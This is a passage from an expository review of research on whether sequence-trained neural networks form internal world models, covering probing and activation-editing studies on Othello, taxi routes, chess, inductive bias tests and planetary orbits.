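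The evidence is weaker than it looks from the count because, as in the table, much of the rise comes from the control. With worked examples, random erasure did less damage in all 15 combinations, while erasing the map did more damage in only 8. If worked examples make a model more robust to damage in general, random erasure is the right comparison, because it shows that the model did not become equally robust to losing the map. But the effect of random erasure may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the map. A more direct sign is that erasing the map did more harm than random erasure in 9 of the 15 combinations with 16 worked examples, and in 1 of the 15 with none.

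Other abilities explain much of the gain in accuracy. On the 4-by-4 grid, the six rule examples and the question together rule out 13 of the 16 fruits, and models increasingly learned to choose among the remaining three. Shuffling the final walk destroys the information about the layout, but the Qwen3 models did almost as well with a shuffled walk as with an intact one. Larger commercial models lost much more accuracy, so they seem to rely on the walk. One of them, GPT-6.1-Terra, exceeded 80 percent with 32 worked examples and an intact walk. The erasure experiments require access to the activations, so they cover only open models.

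### Correcting the internal state

Erasing a network's internal map can show that the network needs the map to succeed. When the network fails, we can use Harding's test for misrepresentation, which involves correcting the internal state and seeing whether the error disappears. Misrepresenting a property differs from having no representation of it, in which case there is nothing to correct.

The correction must show up on every plausible probe without changing other properties. A probe is plausible if it is accurate and reads the activations in a way that the later layers could. If those layers are linear, for example, the probe should be linear. Harding suggests training several such probes, because a correction that shows up on only one may miss the directions the network relies on.

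It also matters that these probes learn from the true value of the property and not from the network's output. Alignment search is trained to find a direction that removes an error, so it could probably find one even if the network hadn't misrepresented anything.

Suppose the corridor network wrongly rules out a step right when the walker is in cell 4, and the probes indicate cell 5. We edit the activation until they indicate cell 4. If the probability of a step right rises to about 1/3, the wrongly encoded position probably caused the error. But an edit to cell 2 or 3 should have the same effect, because the ideal predictions for the next move are the same in cells 2, 3 and 4. The test therefore shows only that the network had mistakenly placed the walker at the wall. If the network carries the cell number forward from move to move, we can distinguish the three cells by feeding it a step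 right after each edit. Only the edit to cell 4 should then make it rule out another step right.

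## What did the Othello experiments establish?

The best-studied world model that arose through training rather than design is in a small transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers can work out the true board after every move, so they can check what the network encodes against it. About a year later, new work replaced the first account of how the network encodes the board, and further work has qualified the other findings.

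In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. If a row reads black, white, white, empty, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. A list of moves shows where the discs are, but finding their colours requires replaying the game.

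In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network was given each game only as a list of the squares played, without a board, the rules or a description of which squares are neighbours. After training, its top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93.29 percent before training.

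Li and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised games by training another one without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate only rose to 0.02 percent. This network can't have memorised the test sequences, although its training games may have included some of the same boards, reached through other orders of play.

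Checking only the network's top choice somewhat overstates how well it follows the rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had a network of this kind generate 1,000 whole games by drawing each move from its predicted probabilities. It made no illegal moves in 885 of them, which works out to roughly one illegal move in 500 across all the games.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the probes' error rate in the best layer of each network.

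| Network | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on tournament games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The nonlinear probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network. If the probe were powerful enough to work out the board by itself, it should have succeeded there too, so training must have put the board into a much more readable form. Linear probes did badly even on the trained networks, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly.

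### Changing the board inside the network

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose E6 holds a white disc and we want the network to treat it as black. We take the activations x at the latest move and repeat the step

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's loss for the altered board and α sets the size of the step. Each step moves the activations towards values from which the probe reads a black disc on E6. The next layer partly restores the white disc, because it also draws on activations that the edit left alone. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in every later layer, and got the best results by editing the last five layers.

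"Emergent World Representations" edited the network's internal activations to represent an altered board, then compared the N legal moves on that board with the N moves the network ranked highest. It counted both the missing legal move and the illegal move that took its place, so each wrong move counts as two errors. Over 1,000 boards, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, or about 6 wrong moves per 100 boards instead of 134.

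"Emergent World Representations" repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned from its training games which moves are legal on such boards. The natural explanation is that its later layers work out legal moves from the encoded squares. Edits can succeed through pathways that a network doesn't normally use, but it would be surprising if such a pathway produced the right set of moves on so many unfamiliar boards.

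Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time to see which squares affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered in the network trained on tournament games. Tournament players choose moves to win, so more of the board helps predict them.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned the conclusion that the encoding is nonlinear. They changed the probes' labels for each square from black, white and empty to "mine" (a disc of the player about to move), "yours" (a disc of the opponent) and empty. In the best layer, a linear probe was right 99.6 percent of the time with the new labels, compared with 75.0 percent with the old ones.

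A small calculation shows how the labels can make such a difference. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opposing disc. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. To detect this, a linear probe would need w₁m + w₂t + b to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases are m = t = 1 and m = t = −1. Their scores average b, so b must be positive. The scores for the two white cases also average b, so b must also be negative. This is impossible, so no linear probe can read the colour from m and t, although together they determine it.

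The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a fixed direction to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Emptying a square left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

This result bears on whether the network's model is a copy or a tool. The network labels each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, whereas an onlooker would label it by colour. The network's labels suit its task better because the same test for a legal move works for both players. If discs were labelled by colour, the test would also have to take into account whose turn it is.

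Inside the network, the label for a black disc alternates between "mine" and "yours" even when the disc stays unchanged on the board. Both labels are accurate, so this is compatible with the mirror view's requirement of accuracy, but it shows that the task can determine which categories an accurate model uses to represent the world.

Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine one that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or, equally, a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

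### Does the network encode the layout of the board?

A probe that reads 64 squares separately doesn't show that the network encodes which squares are next to each other. Such a probe has 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and its contents. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with a probe that scores the contents c of square s as

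rₛᵀ B f_c

Here rₛ is a list of numbers for the square, f_c is a list for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and B is a table calculated from the activations. This probe reached 99 percent accuracy with 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of 98,304. When Lee and colleagues plotted the lists for the squares, they could see the rows and columns of the board. Edits based on the new probe also left almost no errors.

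This looks like a structural correspondence, but whether the network uses it is less clear. The edits change what a square contains but not how the squares are related, so they don't test whether the network relies on those relations. The layout may also come partly from correlations between neighbouring squares. Li and colleagues found a somewhat jumbled grid even in the weights of probes trained on an untrained network.

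### Encoded but not used

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found that labelling pieces "mine" and "yours" works better than labelling them by colour. They then tested smaller networks, including a single-layer network that chose legal moves about 95 percent of the time. Linear probes read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger networks, but editing its representation of the board didn't change its predictions in the expected way. It therefore meets Harding's criterion of information but not the criterion of use, while a four-layer network met both.

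The edit probably failed because it came after the last layer, which is too late even if the board is correct. At that point, a transformer only takes weighted sums of its activations to score the moves. Finding a legal move requires checking whether several squares have the right contents at once, which a weighted sum can't do in general. This may also explain why edits to the 8-layer network worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though the probes were near their most accurate there.

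Late in the game, the network seems to have another way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found the first layer from which they could read off all the legal moves and compared it with the first layer in which their probes got all 64 squares right. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when they checked only the squares that make the moves legal.

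Late in the game, few squares are empty, and a given empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler cue may often be enough to predict legal moves. But the network still uses its representation of the board. When Nanda and colleagues edited that representation after move 30, the network's predictions averaged 0.112 errors against the edited board, compared with 1.988 without the edit. The probes also became less accurate near the end of the game. The network may use the board less because the simpler cue is enough, or it may rely on the cue because it computes the board less accurately.

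### One procedure or many small rules?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the Othello network as a compelling example of an internal model of an external state, and describes it as maintaining a representation of the board. "Maintaining" is misleading if it suggests that the network keeps a single record and updates it after each move, as a person would. Each update would depend on the previous one, so a 60-move game would require about 60 layers, as Nanda and colleagues point out, but the network has eight.

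A 2024 analysis suggested that the network probably combines many independent rules of thumb, each covering a small part of the board, though it didn't rule out a more general procedure alongside them. For example, when a player has just played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, one rule shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. This is often right, because playing A4 often traps discs along that row. It can be wrong when the move was legal because of a line in another direction, and other rules then have to correct it in later layers.

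The network also checks for legal moves using individual neurons that detect particular arrangements of discs. The same analysis counted 1,036 arrangements that each make a particular move legal, and individual neurons in three of the layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Cao and colleagues report that Singh and colleagues later used an automated method and found that the neurons that detect trapped discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

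These findings are compatible with the network having a world model in the sense of a model of the current state, though some readers take them to show that it has none. The probes and edits test whether the network encodes the board and uses it, and a board assembled from hundreds of rules can be just as accurate as one produced by a single rule. The findings matter more if "world model" means a transition model, which for Othello should turn any board and any legal move into the next board. Rules of thumb based on the list of moves might reconstruct nearly every board in ordinary games without being able to do this.

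To test whether the network reconstructs the board from the list of moves each time, we could edit a disc in the board it encodes, give it another move, and check whether the next encoded board includes the edit. If the network does reconstruct the board, the edit may well disappear.

### Squares that don't matter yet

If the network's board is a tool for predicting moves, it should encode some squares better than others. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that don't. Linear probes read the first kind better in every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

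But the probes also recovered the other squares better than chance, so Rofin and colleagues traced where the network had learned them. They split each training update into three parts. The first comes from errors in predicting the next move, and the second from errors in predicting later moves, because the network uses its earlier activations to predict them. The third arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every point in the game, so what it learns at one move changes what it calculates at others. They then retrained the network on the same data in the same order and measured how far each part pushed the encoding of a square towards its final form. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals, and an interval that includes zero means no clear effect.

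| Source of the update | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later moves | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The effect of later moves fits the corridor example, where an ideal predictor has to distinguish cells that don't differ in the next move. Shared weights, by contrast, may lead the network to encode a square when nothing requires it, because the same calculation is useful at other points in the game. A network trained only to predict can therefore end up with a more complete copy of the board than its next prediction requires.

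### Other networks and other rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8 to 6.2 percent of the results were wrong. Legal play is therefore not limited to one design, although all seven models are transformers.

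Yuan and Søgaard also claim stronger evidence for a shared model of the board. They looked for a linear map that aligns one model's activations with another's, and found average similarities between 0.69 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But this compares the models with each other, not with the board. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with that much training still chose illegal moves 24 to 38 percent of the time, so the compared models may have resembled each other without encoding the board correctly.

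Experiments that change the rules are more revealing. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on mixtures of two games. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. If a move traps three white discs, all three turn black in ordinary Othello, but the middle one stays white in the variant. The same list of moves can then lead to two different boards, and the network's input doesn't specify which game is being played.

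The network used largely the same directions to encode the boards of both games, and the directions differed mainly for squares where the games were likely to disagree. Edits based on a probe for one game worked almost as well in the other. A separate signal, which the network built mostly in layers 4 and 5, indicated which game was being played. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game, 48 percent went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. By changing the signal, Chawla and colleagues could raise this share to 68 percent or lower it to 1 percent.

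A second variant removes trapped discs from the board and allows many more moves. Random games of this variant soon include a move that ordinary Othello forbids, so after 12 moves, a sequence that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. On such sequences, probes read the ordinary board with about 99 percent accuracy and the variant's board with only about 67 percent. The network had largely stopped encoding the variant's board, which was possible but very unlikely. This is sensible for a predictor, but in the rare case where the sequence does come from the variant, the network encodes the wrong board.

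### Can the network be wrong about the board?

The Othello edits come close to meeting Harding's third condition, misrepresentation. They change the board encoded in the network from a correct one to an incorrect one, and the network then predicts moves that would be legal on the incorrect board. An error in the encoded board can therefore cause a corresponding error in the predicted moves.

But the researchers introduced those errors themselves. A full test would start with a mistake the network makes on its own, such as the illegal moves in 115 of the 1,000 games that Cao and colleagues generated. If correcting a wrongly encoded square made the network stop predicting the illegal move, the encoding error probably caused the mistake. If the encoded board was already correct, the mistake would have arisen later, when the network computed moves from the board.

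Cao and colleagues replaced a legal move in a game with an illegal one and trained a linear probe on the network's activations to tell the two apart. The probe was right 89 percent of the time. The activations therefore carry information about whether a move broke the rules, but Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses it.

### A world with 64 squares

Othello makes these tests possible because its state is known and small. Each square is empty, black or white, and the rules determine the whole board from the list of moves. In the random games, the odds of each next move depend only on the board and whose turn it is. Training a network to predict these games well therefore strongly favors encoding the board and does little to favor encoding anything else.

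The results were weaker with even slightly more realistic data. The network trained on tournament games chose illegal moves 5.17 percent of the time, and nonlinear probes misclassified at least 9.4 percent of board squares. The change from random to human play may have caused this, but so may the small size of the tournament dataset, which had only about 140,000 games. Cao and colleagues also cite behavioural tests in which a network trained on such games responded differently to the same board depending on the order of moves that led to it.

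In most domains that interest users of language models, a text leaves much of the situation open, and nobody has a complete list of the facts that make up its state. Researchers therefore have no equivalent of the correct Othello board against which to judge a probe or an edit. Choosing labels is also harder. Researchers began with the wrong labels even in Othello, where each square has only three possible contents.

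## Can a network predict well without the right model of its domain?

Probes and interventions require access to a network's activations, but researchers can also test for a world model by checking whether the network's outputs fit the rules of its domain. The simplest such test counts how often the top prediction is legal, as in the Othello experiments. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a network can score almost perfectly on this test and still have a badly wrong model.

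"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a variant of Connect-4 as an example. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for n discs, until the board is full. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the state is the number of discs in each column. A program that ignores the moves so far and gives every column a probability of 1/7 can choose an illegal move only if at least one column is full. With n = 1,000, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 percent, of all possible boards have no full column. Across all possible boards, the program's moves are therefore legal more than 99 percent of the time, even though it uses no information about the board.

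Vafa and colleagues proved that a network has recovered the rules completely if its next-move predictions are perfect, meaning that they give some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal one. But as the example shows, a network can make nearly perfect predictions without having a nearly correct model.

### Comparing longer continuations

In the corridor, cells 2 and 3 have the same legal next moves, so only a longer sequence of moves can tell them apart. More generally, the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, implies that if a domain has finitely many states and no duplicate states, then for any two states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other.

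Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill-Nerode boundary of states q₁ and q₂ as the set of sequences that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ only at the last move. For cells 3 and 2, the boundary includes "left, left" and "stay, left, left". It doesn't include "left, left, right", because that sequence already fails from cell 2 at the second move. Boundary sequences can be long. For one pair of Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves, the shortest has 4 moves and the longest has 30, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to distinguish the boards.

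A trained network gives almost every move some probability, so the tests need a cut-off. Vafa and colleagues count a sequence as accepted if the network gives each of its moves a probability above 0.01. They then run two tests:

- Compression: take two histories that lead to the same state. The network should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers draw 30 continuations that it accepts after the first history, and the pair fails if the network rejects any of them after the second.
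- Distinction: take two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that really is legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

The Connect-4 program accepts every sequence after every history, so it gets a perfect score for compression and zero for distinction recall.

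### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Their street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them, and the networks never received it. They took the start and end points of real rides and generated three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each training sequence gives the origin and destination, followed by compass directions such as "N" or "SW".

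All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100 percent of their top predictions were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection 91 to 99 percent of the time. For new pairs of intersections, 97 percent of the shortest-path network's routes were the true shortest path.

The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's move with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The last four columns give the share of routes that were valid.

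| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The random-walk network did much better than the others, but it still failed the compression test half the time. When the test used continuations of only one move, the network scored 100 percent.

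To draw the map implied by the network's outputs, Vafa and colleagues collected its routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could. When a route contained an impossible move, it added a false street, choosing the one that let the route continue longest. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. The researchers also added random errors to correct routes, making the same share of them invalid as in the network's output. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's problem was an incoherent map rather than occasional random errors.

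This control may be too mild. Relabelling one move leaves the rest of the route intact, so adding a single false street to the map can often account for the change. A network that misrepresents the taxi's position may then produce several moves that no single false street can explain, even if it encodes every street correctly.

### Is the map wrong, or the position on it?

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same random-walk network and found a largely accurate map. They averaged the activations at each intersection, then identified the taxi's position on new rides by finding the average closest to the current activation. This method was right at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of intersections.

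They also tested whether the network uses this information. They picked moments when the taxi was one move from its destination and edited the activations to encode another intersection one move away, but in a different direction. In 200 tests, the network predicted the right move for the new intersection 93 percent of the time. It never did so without an edit, and did so 8 percent of the time with randomly chosen intersections.

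Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network represents the streets, which make up the transition model. They inserted the encoding of an intersection, gave the network a move, and recorded which intersection's encoding grew the most. For 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets, it was the intersection the move leads to. The network also seems to update its position from move to move. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the encoded positions at earlier moves cut the accuracy of reading the current position from 99.8 to 14.8 percent.

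If the map is accurate, something else must explain the illegal moves. The 6,400 pairs lie a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 for the rides in training. The encoding of the current intersection weakens late in a ride that is still far from its destination. The network packs about 4,500 intersections into roughly 244 dimensions, so their directions overlap, and a wrong intersection can dominate when the current one is weakly encoded. Beckmann and colleagues looked at states at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go. These were 0.1 percent of states in ordinary rides and 5.4 percent in a rerun of the map test, but 57.4 percent of the rides that left the street map did so in one of these states.

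The compression test has a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection after both histories, so the failures must have arisen later, during the continuations. When they kept the same histories but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A network can therefore score low because the remaining ride is long and unusual, even if its activations correctly encode that two histories end in the same place.

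They then strengthened the encoding of the correct intersection after every move. This raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. As in Harding's test for misrepresentation, correcting the encoded position removed many of the errors. Some remained, so a weak position signal is probably not the whole explanation.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "world model" means. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues defined it by outputs, so a network recovers the world model only if it accepts every legal sequence and no others. By that definition their verdict is correct, and the network's directions would still send people the wrong way at times. But failing this test doesn't show that the network lacks a map. The reply also applies well only to the random-walk network. In the two networks trained on shortest paths, only 12.7 and 17.1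 percent of intersections met the 90 percent standard, so their failures under detours may well come from a poor map.

The original networks may also have needed more training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the random walks for six passes through the data, because performance was still improving after the original study's single pass. With ordinary next-token prediction, compression reached 0.65, and 85 percent of routes were valid when detours occurred at 75 percent of steps. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original 0.50 and 74 percent, because the test pairs differed.

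Teoh and colleagues also tried an extra training task, in which a small second network predicts the transformer's next last-layer activations from the current ones and the next move. This rewards the transformer for keeping a summary it can update step by step. Compression rose to 0.71 and detour success to 95 percent. A different method, which trains the network to predict several future moves, scored only 0.32 on compression but still reached 87 percent on detours. A network's compression score therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it handles detours.

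### Random games, expert games and hostile opponents

Training data made a similar difference in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks from the original Othello study. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When they replaced 10 percent of each network's moves with random legal ones, 97 percent of the first network's games were valid, compared with 5 percent of the second's.

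The low scores for championship training are hard to interpret. A good predictor of expert play should give a terrible but legal move a very low probability, and the 0.01 cut-off would then count that move as illegal. The detour results don't depend on the cut-off, so they are better evidence of a real weakness, at least on boards that experts would rarely reach.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the cut-off by searching for a counterexample. They call a network sound if the move it chooses is legal after every possible legal sequence, so a single illegal move refutes it. In their chess experiments, an adversary plays White against the network. After the moves s, the most effective adversary picks the legal move a that makes this quantity as large as possible:

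max M(b | s, a), over all illegal replies b

Here M is the probability the network gives to a reply. The adversary always plays legally, but steers the game towards positions where the network is most likely to break the rules.

Balogh and Jelasity used four methods to train 24 networks on chess games that were random, played by humans or played by chess engines. On ordinary test games, the networks with the largest training sets chose legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time. An adversary then played 1,000 games against each of the 24 networks, starting from openings in that network's training data and trying to force an illegal move. It succeeded at least once against every network, and in 97 percent of games against a network trained on 10 million random games by next-token prediction.

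A network trained the same way on 16 million human games seemed more robust, since the adversary succeeded in slightly under 40 percent of games. When the games began with 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening, the adversary succeeded in 86 percent. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that such a network usually keeps the game close to positions it has seen, because it predicts good moves and not just legal ones.

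Soundness is so strict that a player who knew the rules perfectly would fail if they carelessly made one illegal move in a thousand games. Many of the networks also broke down suddenly when a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Those networks are therefore not sound, but the breakdown may have more to do with how transformers handle long inputs than with chess. The standard is also too lenient in another way. In the corridor, a network that always predicts "stay" is sound because staying is legal everywhere, but it needn't encode the walker's cell.

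The experiments also included an adversary designed to mislead a linear probe for the board, but it was much less effective. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14 percent of the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. A wrongly encoded board would therefore explain few of these errors. But the probe read the last layer, and the Othello experiments suggest that an encoded board may no longer matter there.

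### What does a network learn from a few examples?

The tests so far use the task the network learned in training. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues proposed the inductive bias probe, which gives the network new tasks. When a small amount of data leaves several rules open, the rule a learner tends to adopt is its inductive bias. If a network has a model of the corridor, it should tend to adopt rules that depend only on the walker's cell. The procedure is:

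1. Assign 0 or 1 to each cell at random.
2. Label 100 walks with the digit of the cell where they end.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these walks, which means training it further on the new task.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other walks.
5. Repeat this for 100 random assignments, starting from the original network each time.

Let m(x) be a fine-tuned copy's prediction for walk x, and φ(x) the cell where x ends. The two scores are

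respecting state = Pr( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Each copy should give the same digit to walks that end in the same cell, and often different digits to walks that end in different cells. On the published scale, an uninformative network scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The table gives results for the five-cell corridor and for Othello, where the state is the board. The LSTM and Mamba-2 networks carry forward only a running summary.

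| Network | Corridor: respecting | Corridor: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the trained networks predicted legal moves every time in the corridor and more than 99 percent of the time in Othello. But training on Othello didn't make the transformer better at respecting the board, and made it worse at distinguishing boards.

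Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group together states with the same legal next moves, which is enough to predict a single move. To test this, they calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs of states with different legal moves and pairs of different states with the same legal moves. On Othello boards, the transformer scored 0.63 for the first kind of pair and 0.46 for the second. In the corridor, the scores were 0.71 and 0.63. All five kinds of network showed this pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong without changing the set of legal moves.

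The taxi network suggests that a network can group states in this way without losing the differences between them. Beckmann and colleagues found that 91 percent of intersections had encodings closest to the average for intersections with the same legal moves, yet the network still encoded individual intersections accurately. The grouping also protected it from errors, because when it mistook one intersection for another, a move that was legal at the mistaken intersection was often legal at the true one. If an Othello network arranges boards similarly, a small amount of fine-tuning might pick up the large differences between groups and miss the small ones within them.

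Other results in the 2025 study show that training on Othello did teach the networks something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to answer three new questions, including which colour has more discs. On that question, the transformer's accuracy was 75.4 percent without earlier training on Othello and 95.6 percent with it. The earlier training improved all five kinds of network on all three questions.

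They also report that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these questions. Their combined score is the respecting score divided by one minus the distinguishing score, and they published its correlations with performance without plus or minus signs. The published scores show that these correlations are negative. Across the ten trained and untrained networks, the correlations with accuracy on the three questions are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with a better combined score did worse. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for part of this, but the correlations stay negative without it. The evidence doesn't support using this combined score to predict how well a network will transfer.

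### Orbits without gravity

In the best-known experiment of the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should follow F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between planet and sun. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. For five samples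 of solar systems, it found five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas didn't include the distance. Such a search returns a formula even when no simple law fits, so these results are better evidence that the predictions followed no simple law than that the network used five strange ones.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the network, because the other method, which recovered the correct law in all five samples, received the masses directly. Nobody could work out a planet's mass from the positions, since it has no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left only distance to explain changes in force within an orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses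 in the same range, where each visibly moves the other, and its force predictions still gave a nonsensical law.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. Before training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. In the released network, the best linear fit from these vectors to a coordinate had an R² of only about 0.86. This distortion makes it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance.

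Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this too and found that it worked less well. Small errors build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, but adding random noise to the inputs during training largely solved this problem. With the best settings for each method, using numbers led to smaller errors than using tokens for every amount of training data. The transformers still didn't favour Newton's variables until the researchers also limited how far back they could look:

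| Positions the network can use | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network seems to use Kepler's description when given a long history, fitting an ellipse and continuing along it, and Newton's when given two positions. Its predictions were more accurate with the long history, apparently because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. On the tool view, Kepler's description is the better model for this task, even though Newton's explains more.

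These experiments used simpler data than the original ones, with one planet and a sun of fixed strength. They also relied on linear probes without interventions, and a probe might find the force too easily. If r₋, r and r₊ are the previous, current and next positions, and Δt is the time between them, then the force per unit of mass is approximately

(r₊ − 2r + r₋) ÷ Δt²

The force is a weighted sum of two inputs and the correct output, so a probe could recover a rough value for it from any network that predicts the next position well. That may be why even the long-history network reached 0.9. Only an intervention on the encoded force could show whether the short-history network uses it.

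### Does failure to transfer show that no model exists?

Vafa and colleagues infer from the poor results after fine-tuning that their networks rely on task-specific shortcuts. This follows only if a network with a world model would use it when fine-tuned on a small amount of data.

The corridor gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a network stores the walker's cell as a single number from 1 to 5 and uses that number to make its predictions. There are 32 ways to assign 0 or 1 to five cells. A weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce only the 10 in which the digit changes at most once along the corridor. For an assignment such as 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, fine-tuning has to learn a new calculation from the cell number, and 100 examples may not be enough. The network could then score low even though it contains a perfect model of the current state.

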